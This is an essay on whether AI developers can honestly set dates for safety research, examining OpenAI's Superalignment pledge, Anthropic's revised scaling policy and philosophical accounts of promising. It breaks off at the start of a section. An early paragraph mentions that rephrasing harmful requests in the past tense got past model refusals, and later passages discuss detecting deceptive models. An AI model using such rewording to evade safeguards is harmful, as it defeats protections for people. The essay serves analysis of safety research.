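# Can progress in AI safety research honestly be promised on a schedule?

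## What a dated research promise can cover

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways nobody wanted. Much of this work happens at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A large part of AI safety research concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably act as its developers intend, including when nobody checks. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better. When a model writes software too complex for the people judging it to follow, their ratings become unreliable, and researchers are still looking for an alternative.

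Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a model and why it produced a particular output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written for governments, a model consists of billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Other researchers test safeguards. For example, developers train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and testers then try to get around the refusal. This is called red-teaming. The report cites work in which rewording harmful requests in the past tense was enough to get around a model's refusals.

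The field cannot yet offer the assurance that older safety-critical industries give. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists have no robust, quantifiable way to show that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's overview of its own research, calls safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use) "extremely nascent" compared with those in other industries.

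Most of what developers do about these risks is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. Developers have only weak commercial reasons to do more, because many of the harms would fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, and a company that holds back a model for extra testing may fall behind a rival that does not. A company can use a public pledge to tell governments, customers and possible recruits that it will do the work anyway. Governments sometimes ask for these pledges. From 2023 on, the White House collected voluntary commitments from 16 AI companies, with greater public trust as one of its stated goals. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that some of the wording was vague ("protect children", for example) and that only the commitment on public reporting gave the public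 any way to check what a company had done.

### Inputs, interim outputs, outcomes and reports

Suppose a developer wants a method that reliably detects when a model is deceiving its users. That method is the outcome the research aims for. The money, staff time and computing power the developer spends on it are inputs. Before the method exists, if it ever does, the researchers will finish smaller pieces of work, called interim outputs, such as a set of test cases in which a model is known to lie, a prototype that works on a small model, or a write-up of an approach that failed. The developer can also set a reporting date, a day on which it will tell the public what it did and did not do.

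A developer has much more control over its chips and its reporting than over whether its research succeeds. It can move chips from one team to another, and it can publish a report even after a bad year. But whether a method for detecting deception works depends on how deception shows up inside a model, which the developer can't decide.

The boundaries are sometimes unclear. A prototype that must reach a stated accuracy comes early in the work, like any interim output, but nobody can schedule the accuracy. One solution is to set a date for reporting on the work, not for achieving a particular result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company's public list of safety goals, most of them with target dates, includes an example. By 15 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish either a proposal on how governments could target the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided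 against publishing one. It can meet that date even if the proposal comes to nothing.

### Commitment, goal, forecast

A date means little unless the reader knows what follows if the developer misses it. A hard commitment is a promise to do something by a date, and missing the date breaks the promise. A public goal is a target that the developer tries to hit and reports on, without promising to hit it. A forecast is an estimate of how likely something is by a date, and it doesn't commit anyone to making it happen.

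The distinction between the first two comes from an Anthropic document. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers catastrophic risk, to require the roadmap. It described the roadmap's contents as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" against which it would openly grade its progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, records Anthropic's statement that falling short of these goals would still "reflect poorly" on the company.

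In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accepted the idea of combining hard commitments with aspirational goals, but argued that it works only if some of the commitments really are hard, and found none that were. GovAI, however, listed a recurring duty in the same policy, a Risk Report every three to six months. That duty would be an exception only if Anthropic would treat a missed report as a broken promise.

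Forecasts tend to be the vaguest of the three. Anthropic thinks it "plausible" that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in some fields, and it expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. "Plausible" could mean a wide range of probabilities. With a numerical forecast such as 15%, the event happening once wouldn't refute it, but readers could score a series of such forecasts against what happened.

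Each of the four things can appear at any of the three strengths. All the examples in the table come from one imaginary developer that wants to detect deception in its models.

| | Hard commitment | Public goal | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | We will reserve 2,000 chips for the deception team from January to December 2027. | We aim to have 40 researchers on the team by June 2027 and will publish the headcount then. | We think it 70% likely that the team's budget will have doubled by 2028. |
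| **Interim output** | We will publish our test cases on 31 March 2027, finished or not. | We are trying to get a prototype running on a small model by September 2027 and will say whether we managed it. | There is about an even chance that the prototype will run on our largest model by the end of 2027. |
| **Outcome** | By the end of 2028 we will have a method that reliably detects deception in our models. | Our target for such a method is the end of 2028, and we will report how close we have come. | We put the chance of having such a method by the end of 2028 at 15%. |
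| **Report** | On 1 July and 1 January we will publish what we spent, what we finished and what failed. | We aim to publish each half-yearly report within 30 days and will note any delay. | Our first report will probably appear in the spring of 2027. |

Two of the cells seem odd. A hard commitment to an outcome amounts to promising a discovery. A forecast about a report sounds evasive, because the developer decides whether the report appears.

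### The Superalignment announcement, clause by clause

Real announcements seldom contain only one kind of statement. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) is short, but it contains nearly every kind of statement in the table.

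The first is an input. OpenAI was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute means computing power) to the problem. The clause is in the present tense and unqualified, so it is a firm commitment. Leike also treated it as one two weeks later, when he told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nobody had forced OpenAI to make that commitment.

Reports differed on what the 20% was a share of. The South China Morning Post described it as a share of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", while *Superalignment*, a news report in The Decoder, described it as a share of what the company had secured by that day. Wiblin's introduction called it 20% of OpenAI's computational resources, with no qualifier. Leike settled the point in favour of the narrower reading when he told Wiblin that the figure covered everything OpenAI had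 access to at that moment, plus everything it had put in purchase orders for. He added that the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his team.

A pledge of a fifth of the compute a company has already secured can be much smaller than a pledge of a fifth of all its compute. If a company has 100 units on the day of the pledge, counting orders, and its total doubles every year, it will have 1,600 units after four years. A fifth of what it had secured at the start would still be 20 units, just over 1% of the new total, while a fifth of everything would be 320. When Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, asked whether the proportion would hold as new compute came in, Leike said that it depended on how things went, and that the team might need less or might have to ask for more.

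OpenAI also didn't publish how much compute it had secured or how much it would give the team each year, so outsiders couldn't check its progress on the pledge. This began to matter in May 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised compute.

A research promise can also set a date for an outcome. OpenAI's goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which Leike took to mean by mid-2027. The word "goal" makes this a public goal, though a hurried reader could take it for more, because the announcement's opening paragraph says OpenAI is starting the team "to solve this problem within four years". The scope is narrower than it sounds. Leike told Filan that the team was seeking the technical means to align a superintelligence with some set of human values, and he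 treated choosing those values and preventing misuse as separate questions. When Filan asked what would happen if the team missed the date, Leike answered, "We have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal." That duty to report is part of what makes a target a public goal in the full sense, but Leike stated it in an interview, and the announcement does not include it.

OpenAI immediately hedged the goal, calling it incredibly ambitious and saying that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". It was optimistic that a focused effort could solve the problem, but gave no probability. Leike was no more exact in conversation, where he called the plan "likely to succeed". OpenAI hedged only the outcome, not the sentence about compute, and to that extent it sensibly distinguished input from outcome.

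OpenAI gave no dates for the interim outputs. It wanted first to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and it listed three steps: develop a training method, validate the model, then stress-test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the team's techniques caught them. It expected its priorities to "evolve substantially". When Filan asked for dates, Leike gave rough ones. After two years he would want a good sense of which techniques could align the automated researcher, and after three years he would want to be mostly done building it, assuming that AI models had become capable enough by then.

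As for reports, OpenAI wrote that it was "planning to share more on our roadmap in the future". This states an intention but gives no date. A roadmap published in 2040 would satisfy it, so nobody could ever have shown that OpenAI had broken it. This was the easiest part of the announcement to put a date on, since OpenAI could have named a day without knowing how the research would go.

OpenAI said in a footnote that it would not call the problem solved until it had also persuaded researchers in machine learning and AI safety, with evidence and arguments, that the solution was real. This is a test for the outcome rather than a commitment or a forecast, and it leaves the verdict to people outside the company. Leike told Filan that this was because it is easy to convince yourself of things you have an incentive to believe. The test is still loose, since OpenAI named no judges and did not say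 how many sceptics it would have to persuade. In the same footnote, OpenAI said it hoped the team's findings would help the company and the community to plan if the team could not reach very high confidence in its solutions.

### The two sides

Defenders of undated pledges argue that a date for a breakthrough in alignment research is a guess presented as a plan, because the field has no settled definition of its goal and no agreed way to tell whether anyone has reached it. They add that a company would be tempted to improve any number fixed in advance as the test of progress and neglect the safety it was meant to measure.

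Critics answer that a company controls how much it spends on safety, which unfinished work it shows and when it reports, so it can set dates for all three without predicting a discovery. If it sets no dates, they say, outsiders cannot check whether it kept its promises.

The defence of undated pledges combines several people's arguments. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) supplies much of the first half. It argues that alignment is ill-defined and that nobody can solve it once and for all, and it discusses how optimising a stand-in measure can break its link to the real aim. But the paper's main argument is against the belief that alignment alone would make AI safe, and it does not defend undated pledges. Another premise comes from Leike, who told Filan that the field was "still trying to figure out the basics" in the same conversation in which he defended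 a four-year deadline.

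## When a promise with a date is honest

Leike was not contradicting himself, because a researcher can work towards a date while admitting that the field lacks the basics, as long as listeners understand how reliable the date is. Philosophers have written a good deal about what speakers owe their listeners when they say that something will happen but have reason to think it might not. Their examples are mostly wedding vows, late papers and election campaigns, but a company that promises research faces the same difficulty.

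### Intention, belief and assurance

In 1969 the philosopher John Searle held that a promise is sincere when the speaker intends to do what she promises, which he took to include believing that it can be done. Beddor's *Moorean Promises* traces the link between promising and intending to David Hume. Searle's conditions are easy to meet. A mathematician who gives herself one chance in fifty of finding a proof by June can intend to find it and believe that it is possible, but promising it would mislead anyone who heard her.

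The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon's encyclopedia entry *Promising* (1998) distinguishes two explanations of why promises bind. Some philosophers appeal to the rules of a useful social practice, and others see a broken promise as a direct wrong to the person who expected it to be kept. Scanlon takes the second view. On his account, if I deliberately lead you to expect that I will do something, knowing that you want to be sure of it, and we both understand that this is what I am doing, then I must do it unless you release me or I have some special justification. Pomona College's course notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023) contrast this with Scanlon's weaker principles about raising expectations, which sometimes let a speaker give a warning instead of doing what the listener expects.

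The notes also retell Scanlon's story of the guilty secret. A man asks you to promise that you won't tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have done nothing differently if you had refused, but on Scanlon's view you still owe him your silence, because you gave him the assurance he wanted.

If a promise gives assurance, an honest speaker should not give more assurance than they have. Beddor sets a very high standard, that people should promise only what they know they will do. His evidence is that "I promise to walk your dog, but I don't know whether I will" sounds absurd to English speakers, and that speakers of Vietnamese, Afrikaans, Serbian, Mandarin and Japanese found similar sentences just as bad. In February 1973 the North Vietnamese negotiator Lê Đức Thọ pressed Henry Kissinger to promise faster mine clearance, and Kissinger replied, "I can't promise what I don't know."

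The oddness goes away if we replace "promise" with "intend". A co-author can say that she intends to finish her revisions by Friday but doesn't know whether she will. Promising differs from intending in roughly the way a hard commitment differs from a public goal, which is why a developer can honestly publish a goal that it would be wrong to promise.

### Effort and discovery

Under Beddor's rule, some promises that people value are hard to make honestly. For example, a smoker might promise his wife that he will quit, knowing that most people who try fail. He may mislead her whatever he expects, because the promise seems insincere if he thinks he will probably fail too, and he seems to be ignoring the evidence if he thinks he will succeed.

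Berislav Marušić's book *Evidence and Agency* (2015) defends promises like this one. He explained the argument in an interview with Marshall, *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*. He holds that when it is up to us whether we do something, we should settle the question by deciding, based on our reasons for doing it, and we can then rationally believe that we will. Past failures still matter, because we can learn from them how hard the thing will be and how much preparation it needs. But someone who uses them to estimate the odds that they will act is treating their own choice as an event that happens to them. Marušić compares this to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith.

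His example is a marathon that hands out its starting places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of a place and, if you get one, an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would multiply the two and put the chance that you run at 64%. Marušić thinks your decision to run should be conditional on getting a place, because you can't decide to win one, but that you shouldn't add "provided that I don't give up", because whether you run is up to you.

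A discovery is like a starting place awarded by lottery, because no amount of resolve can make a detection method work. Effort does improve the odds in research, as buying extra tickets would in a lottery, but a lab still can't decide to succeed. Marušić's defence therefore covers a lab's promise to keep forty people on deception research through a year when its product teams want them back, but not a promise to produce a working detector.

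Other philosophers reject even the first half. D'Cruz and Kalef argue in *Promising to Try* (2015) that a responsible promiser follows the evidence, and that someone who sees a significant chance of failing should promise only to try. In their example, an Olympic luger's daughter begs her mother to promise a gold medal, and the mother answers that she can't promise to win but promises to try. The mother is committed, but doesn't want her daughter to count on a result that depends partly on rival athletes. Brinkerhoff, in *The Promising Puzzle* (2021), also argues that promising against the evidence is always wrong, but adds that our evidence often supports believing we will succeed where we or others have failed.

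Liberman (2019), in *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, comes close to reversing Marušić's view. She accepts promises that outside events might defeat, if the listener knows about the risk. A farmer can promise his daughter the farm when both know the government might seize it for a road. She objects to promises made by people who doubt their own willpower, because such promises are either in bad faith or unrealistic.

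This dispute is mostly about willpower, and none of the positions in it gives much support to a lab that promises a breakthrough. Marušić would have the lab make its promise conditional, Beddor would tell it not to promise, and D'Cruz and Kalef would have it promise to try. Liberman is the most permissive, but she still requires the promiser to believe, blamelessly, that they will be able to deliver. A lab that gives itself a 15% chance of success does not believe that, even if it publishes the figure.

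For a promise with a date, the arguments come down to four conditions:

1. The speaker intends to do the thing by the date.
2. The speaker has looked at the evidence and believes that it can be done by then.
3. Success is up to the speaker. If something else has a say, the speaker names it as a condition or gives the odds.
4. The listener ends up no more confident than the speaker.

### A proof, a cure and a fifth of the computers

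A mathematician who promises a proof by June usually fails the third condition, because the statement may be false and have no proof. But if she already has a complete draft and needs only to write it up, meeting the date depends mostly on her work, and she can promise it much as Marušić's runner promises to run. Her record still matters. Marušić points out that if you often make mistakes in long calculations, you don't know that today's result is right even when it is, and the same goes for a mathematician whose drafts tend to have gaps. She could honestly promise to work on nothing else until June and to circulate whatever she has on the 30th, dead ends included.

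The surgeon who promises a cure is in a worse position, because the patient may choose the operation on the strength of it. Liberman mentions a patient who begs a surgeon to promise success, and she thinks the surgeon may promise to try. One could defend promising success outright, since a calmer patient may cope better. D'Cruz and Kalef concede that someone might rightly promise to catch a child who won't otherwise jump from a burning building, even if the catch is doubtful. But the good such a promise does is a reason to make it even though it is misleading. Liberman also allows promises that make success more likely, such as a runner's promise to a partner that keeps both of them going, but a surgeon's promise doesn't affect a tumour in that way.

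The company that promises a fifth of its computers to safety research can meet all four conditions, because allocating computers is a decision. It can list the things that could still stop it, such as a supplier failing to deliver. It shouldn't promise merely to try. Marušić thinks that promising to try to be faithful rings hollow because nothing can prevent you from being faithful. D'Cruz and Kalef make a similar complaint about a car salesman who takes your deposit on Friday and will only "promise to try" to hold the car until Monday. The hedge benefits only him, since holding the car takes little effort.

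The risk with such a pledge is that the company will want the computers back. Liberman's example is a guest who promises to come to your party on Friday but would drop it for a cooler one. He intends to come now, but he has not committed himself in the way a promise requires. A company that would take back the computers as soon as a product launch needed them has made the same kind of promise.

It is also harder to say what a company intends than what a guest intends. The head of research who announces the pledge may be sincere even if the people who assign the chips never agreed to it. The best evidence of a company's intention is probably its budget and allocation records. Fortune's report that OpenAI's Superalignment team had never received its promised compute was evidence of a broken pledge, but it did not establish whether anyone had lied in July 2023. The company might have meant the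 pledge and then given in to other demands.

### Missed dates and pledges nobody can miss

Suppose a developer announces in 2026 that it will have a reliable detector of deception by the end of 2028, and 2028 ends without one. If its directors never meant to fund the work, or if the team had told them privately that it could not be done by then, the developer lied.

If the directors believed in the date but never asked the team for an estimate, or heard one and dismissed it, they were sincere but reckless. Most people who expect to beat the usual odds have some story about why they are different. D'Cruz and Kalef warn that wishful thinking notoriously influences such stories, but they don't think this rules the stories out. Unlike mere confidence, an unusual method or a prototype that already works is real evidence in a lab's favour.

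A third developer might have announced the same target with a stated 60% chance of meeting it, funded the work, and failed in good faith when its prototype did not work on a new generation of models. At the end of 2028, all three cases look alike from outside, since each developer named a date and has no detector. They differ in what each developer believed and spent along the way, and outsiders can see that only if the developer publishes a record of it.

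Suppose the developer had said only that it was "committed to real progress on detecting deception in the coming years". Nothing that could happen by 2028 would break this pledge, which makes it the safest of the four for the developer. The pledge can mislead even if it isn't a lie.

Liberman thinks it is wrong to lead people into false beliefs that matter to them, or to knowingly let them form such beliefs. So a developer has to consider how readers will interpret its words. If it promises to spend "significant resources" on safety, some readers will imagine a fifth of its budget and others a fiftieth. If the true figure is a fiftieth and the developer knows that many readers imagine a fifth, the vague wording misleads them just as a false number would. The confusion over OpenAI's 20% was a milder case.

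Marušić makes a related complaint about promises to try. Liberman quotes him as saying that a guest who promises to try to come, without saying what would stop her, "in effect reserves the right to choose not to come." Liberman adds that voters can't judge whether a politician has kept such a promise. The same is true of a research pledge without a date or an amount.

Vagueness does no harm when everyone allows for it. Liberman thinks this may be true of some campaign promises, because only very naive voters expect politicians to keep all of them. A developer might say the same of its press releases. But this defence works only if the public already discounts what the developer says, in which case the developer gains little by saying it.

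It also raises a question about Scanlon's theory. If promises bind because they give assurance, a company that nobody believes might not be bound by anything it says, yet a reputation for breaking pledges should not excuse a company from keeping the next one. Encarnacion (2024) objects in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* that the theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises, and he amends it to avoid this.

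### Withdrawing a promise

A promise can be honest when someone makes it and stop being honest later if the speaker no longer means to keep it. Anthropic faced this problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions implied that the company would pause training or deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped this. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while rivals went on, it would fall behind and less careful developers might take the lead.

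Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, disliked the change at first and then came round to it. They argue that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company won't follow in practice, and they set out three courses open to Anthropic:

- It could keep the pause commitment and really pause, and so, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
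- It could keep the commitment and use its escape clause, which let it lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. That would tempt it to argue that the extra risk from its own models was small even when it wasn't.
- It could drop the commitment, explain why, and add new measures such as regular risk reports.

They prefer the last. The four conditions give them a good case, since a company that no longer intends to keep a promise but leaves it on its website is still assuring readers that it does.

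Williams and Freund also wrote that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding, despite the escape clause in a footnote, and failed to correct people who read it that way. They added that some of those people have since lost trust in Anthropic's other commitments.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, made this his main objection in April 2026. He agreed that if Anthropic was not going to keep its promises, it was right to say so in advance. But he said people had relied on those promises, senior employees had talked about the policy as if it were firm, and the company had benefited from that impression. He argued that a company should say prominently when a commitment depends on what its rivals do, and that being right to break a promise doesn't free it from the consequences of having made it. He expected the change to make it harder for AI companies and governments to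 trust one another's commitments.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, granted that the complaint about reliance probably had some truth to it, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had made plans because of it. He also wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

How much this matters depends on why promises bind. Some philosophers, including Neil MacCormick, hold that a promiser's only duty is to prevent the harm that comes from reasonable reliance, so a timely warning is enough. On that view Karnofsky's question is the right one, and the February announcement did much to fulfil Anthropic's duty, at least towards people who had not yet acted on the old policy. It came too late for anyone who had already taken or declined a job because of that policy. On Scanlon's view the missing specifics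 matter less, because the man with the guilty secret wouldn't have changed any plans either. It matters more whether Anthropic deliberately assured people that it would pause. Its escape clause suggests that it didn't mean to do so unconditionally, but a footnote is a poor place to limit an assurance that readers have taken from the main text.

Williams and Freund are persuasive about what Anthropic should have done in February 2026, but they don't show that the earlier policy was honest about how firm it was. On that point their own account supports Mowshowitz, who is partly answering a different question from theirs.

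Williams and Freund also thought that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for its new safety goals. Those goals are not promises, so readers need another way to judge how seriously to take them.

### Ten goals at 70%

A stated probability can guide readers on how much to rely on a promised date. Suppose a lab publishes ten safety goals for the coming year, each with a date, and says it is 70% confident of meeting each one. It should expect to meet seven and miss three. If success on one goal doesn't affect the chance of success on another, the chance of meeting all ten is 0.7^10, or about 3%.

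A lab would therefore be foolish to turn the same list into ten hard commitments. Each might look reasonable on its own, but the lab would have about a 97% chance of breaking at least one. To have a 90% chance of keeping all ten, it would need to be about 99% sure of each.

If the lab does meet all ten goals, they were probably easier than advertised. The lab would meet all ten about 60% of the time if each goal had a 95% chance, but only 3% of the time if each had a 70% chance. A reader who had thought these two cases equally likely beforehand should now be about 95% sure that the goals were the easier ones. If the lab judges its own results, generous marking could also produce a perfect record.

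| Goals met out of ten | Chance if each goal really has a 70% chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3% |
| 9 | 12% |
| 6 to 8 | 70% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 4 or fewer | 5% |

One year doesn't prove much, because five out of ten is an ordinary result for an honest lab, and four or fewer happens about one year in twenty. Over five such years, an honest lab should meet about 35 of its 50 goals. If a lab met only 25 or fewer, outsiders could reasonably conclude that its 70% was inflated, since a lab with honest figures would do that badly less than 1% of the time.

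Real goals aren't fully independent, because they share staff and chips, and one reorganisation can make several fail at once. In the extreme case where all ten succeed or fail together, the lab has a 70% chance of meeting every goal and a 30% chance of meeting none. It still expects to miss three on average, but outsiders can learn much less from a single year, so they need more years of results or more varied goals.

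The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, discourages the lab from claiming 95% to look capable, or 50% to look as though it had beaten the odds. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the forecasts, so lower is better. A lab that meets 70% of its goals will average 0.21 if it says 70%, about 0.27 if it says 95%, and 0.25 if it says 50%. Over enough goals, its best policy is to state the probability it believes.

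Comparing a lab's stated probabilities with its results checks its honesty but reveals little about its ambition. A lab could publish ten trivial goals at 99%, meet them all and score almost perfectly, so readers still have to judge whether the goals were worth setting. The lab also needs some basis for its probabilities. For a test suite or a report, it can look at how long the last few took. For a method nobody has invented yet, it may have nothing comparable, and then it should say so, because a made-up 70% misleads people just as a made-up date does.

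## The argument that safety science is too immature to schedule

Some defenders of undated pledges say that all of alignment research is in the position of a lab with nothing comparable to go on, because the science is too young. Their argument goes like this:

1. Alignment researchers do not share basic concepts, and they do not agree on what would count as solving the problem.
2. In a field like that, nobody can say which steps lead to a solution.
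3. Anyone who honestly sets a date for a result must know the steps that lead to it.
4. So a company that names a date for an alignment result is either guessing or pretending.

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "result". The first two premises are about solving alignment as a whole, but the conclusion excuses undated pledges only if "result" covers much more, including test sets, prototypes and progress reports.

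The premises also come from people with other purposes. The researchers who call alignment immature were mostly advising one another on how to work. The philosophers who argued that nobody can predict discoveries were criticising theories of history and the social sciences.

### Science before its first paradigm

Alignment researchers often call their field "preparadigmatic", a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the foundation for its further work, such as Newton's work on light or Franklin's on electricity. Such an achievement has to be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and has to leave them plenty of problems to solve.

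Before Newton, scientists had no such agreement about light. Some thought that objects give off particles, others that light is a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others that the eye sends something out. Without a common set of beliefs to rely on, each writer started again from the foundations and chose which observations to explain. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters.

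These researchers also had no theory for judging which facts mattered, so they collected whatever was at hand. Chaff that flies to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, but almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention the bounce, because it looked mechanical rather than electrical.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, one function of a paradigm is to supply scientists with puzzles. In Kuhn's strict sense of the word, scientists can assume that a puzzle has a solution, and they share rules about which answers count and how to reach them. A random selection of pieces from two jigsaws would not be a puzzle in this sense, because the pieces might not fit together. Kuhn thought that the most pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer, are often not puzzles in this sense either.

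Kuhn's book best supports the case against dates through its idea of a puzzle. If alignment is not yet a puzzle in his sense, a lab can't assume that a solution exists, let alone that it will find one by 2028.

But the same history includes a useful invention that came before the paradigm. Several experimenters who believed that electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge. At least two people developed it independently in the early 1740s. The fluid theory explained attraction and repulsion badly, but it suggested what to try, and Kuhn doubted that anyone exploring at random would have found the jar. One school in a divided field can therefore plan research and carry it out, even though it can't know in advance that other schools will accept the results.

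### Who calls alignment preparadigmatic

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work, Adam Shimi contrasted alignment with complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. A complexity theorist doesn't need to know who wrote a new paper, because it will usually contain one of a few familiar types of result. A reader of an alignment post has to guess where it fits from the author's name and a few keywords.

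Shimi thought that the goal itself is part of the trouble. Researchers who aim to "make AIs well-behaved" still have to say what kind of AI they expect people to build and what they would count as good behaviour. Some colleagues hoped that a full theory of agency (what it is for something to pursue goals) would make alignment easy. Shimi doubted that a single paradigm would be enough, because sciences usually need several in turn before they can answer such questions, which takes decades at best. He also thought it far too early to choose one definition of the problem for everyone to work on.

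John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, told newcomers to expect to spend a lot of effort explaining their assumptions, tools and strategy, because the field has no shared framework. A philosopher of science writing on the forum LessWrong also defended the label, pointing out that alignment researchers are trying to solve a problem about a technology they can't yet observe. But the philosopher gave ordinary advice for speeding things up, which was to do more experiments and to build and test more models.

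None of them concluded that planning is pointless. Shimi said researchers can do useful work on solutions before they settle the definitions, because each piece of work can rest on a partial answer. He only wanted authors to say which one they had assumed.

### Predicting the wheel

Kuhn described a historical pattern, which can have exceptions. Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre offered a more general argument, which would apply to mature sciences as well as young ones.

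In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper attacked the idea that a theory, such as Marxism, could foretell the course of history. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his 1957 preface, in which he claimed to have refuted this idea "for strictly logical reasons". He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which rests on the idea that if we could say today exactly what we will discover tomorrow, we would have discovered it today.

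MacIntyre illustrates this with a story in *After Virtue*. A man in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is, so he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. He then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

Suppose a lab announces that by the end of 2028 it will have a way to supervise AI systems that are smarter than their supervisors. It can schedule each part of the work only if it can already describe the method well enough to list the parts, and in that case it has already made the discovery and only the engineering is left.

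This is a good argument against detailed roadmaps that depend on discoveries nobody has made. It is much weaker against dates in general, because people can describe an invention by what it should do. MacIntyre's character could have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads within ten years, and his friend would have understood him without either of them inventing anything. Similarly, a lab can say that it hopes to have a test that catches at least 95% of the lies in a given set of cases. Even if the lab has no idea how the test will work, readers will be able to tell whether it exists.

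The lab would need some other reason to expect success by the date, such as how fast similar methods have improved. Popper's argument doesn't exclude that kind of evidence, but it does mean the lab should present the date as a forecast or a goal and leave room for being wrong. Mises Wire's discussion of Popper's argument mentions an objection that Marx described only tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. Whether or not that is right about Marx, a lab can similarly hedge by naming the conditions its forecast depends on.

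If the argument ruled out every date for work that needs new ideas, it would also rule out the dated targets that AI companies set for making their models more capable. Few people who defend undated safety pledges seem to want that conclusion.

MacIntyre thought that much of human life is predictable. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, an outline of the book, lists new concepts, chance events and the moves of people trying to outguess us as things nobody can foresee. It lists statistical regularities and whatever people normally schedule as predictable. So MacIntyre's argument doesn't rule out setting a date for publishing a report.

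The outline also classes our own future decisions as unpredictable. Marušić's answer applies here too, so a company can still promise money and staff. In making the promise, it decides to provide them and doesn't need to predict that decision.

### Building something and discovering something

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, thinks his colleagues have relied too heavily on Kuhn. He notes that Kuhn's ideas are not universally accepted and that the evidence for them is mostly the case studies in his book. He also thinks the comparison is misleading because Kuhn wrote largely about sciences that aim at discovery, such as physics, where people without a shared framework may disagree even about what an explanation is. Alignment researchers want to produce a superintelligence that is good for humanity. In Kwa's view, they agree far more about that goal than about how to reach it, so they could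 learn more from large engineering projects.

He is right that the aim is practical, but the agreement may be shallow. Almost everyone wants AI systems to behave well, but Shimi argued that researchers still have to work out what this means. Großmann similarly complains that alignment is ill-defined. Two teams can agree on a one-sentence aim and still disagree about whether a given system has met it, and promising an outcome by a set date requires a test that both would accept.

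Kuhn's own remarks on engineers also complicate the objection. He thought scientists make fast progress partly because they can choose problems they have good reason to believe they can solve, while engineers, many doctors and most theologians often have to take on a problem because it is urgent, whatever tools they have. Alignment fits this description well. Even if it is engineering, some of the tools it needs are missing, and calling it engineering doesn't make their development any easier to schedule.

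Kwa's other objection is about how a field gets its paradigm. He read Wentworth as suggesting that researchers reach one by explaining their frameworks to each other until they agree. Kwa replied that a framework gains acceptance by producing results that impress people outside it. This is closer to Kuhn's account, in which Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar did more than any other argument to get his theory accepted, although the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

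Kwa therefore suggested that researchers find out which problems their rivals consider important and solve those in their own way. He named five people whose approaches differ: Nate Soares, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and David Bau. A lab could do this by publishing a problem that several of these camps recognise and saying when it will report on its attempt. Since agreement tends to follow results, the field's immaturity would be a reason to set such a test, though not a reason to expect a solution by that date.

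Kwa also thought that theories of AI agents will probably look more like biology than physics, with few elegant laws and a lot of detail. If so, much of the work will come after researchers broadly understand what is going on and can talk to each other, but before they know the exact mechanisms. He thought the Kuhnian picture fit interpretability better than alignment as a whole.

### Work that researchers can check

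The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has divided alignment research by how people judge its quality. He was asking which parts AI systems could safely take over, but his division also helps with scheduling, because nobody can tell whether a lab met a target if nobody can judge the work.

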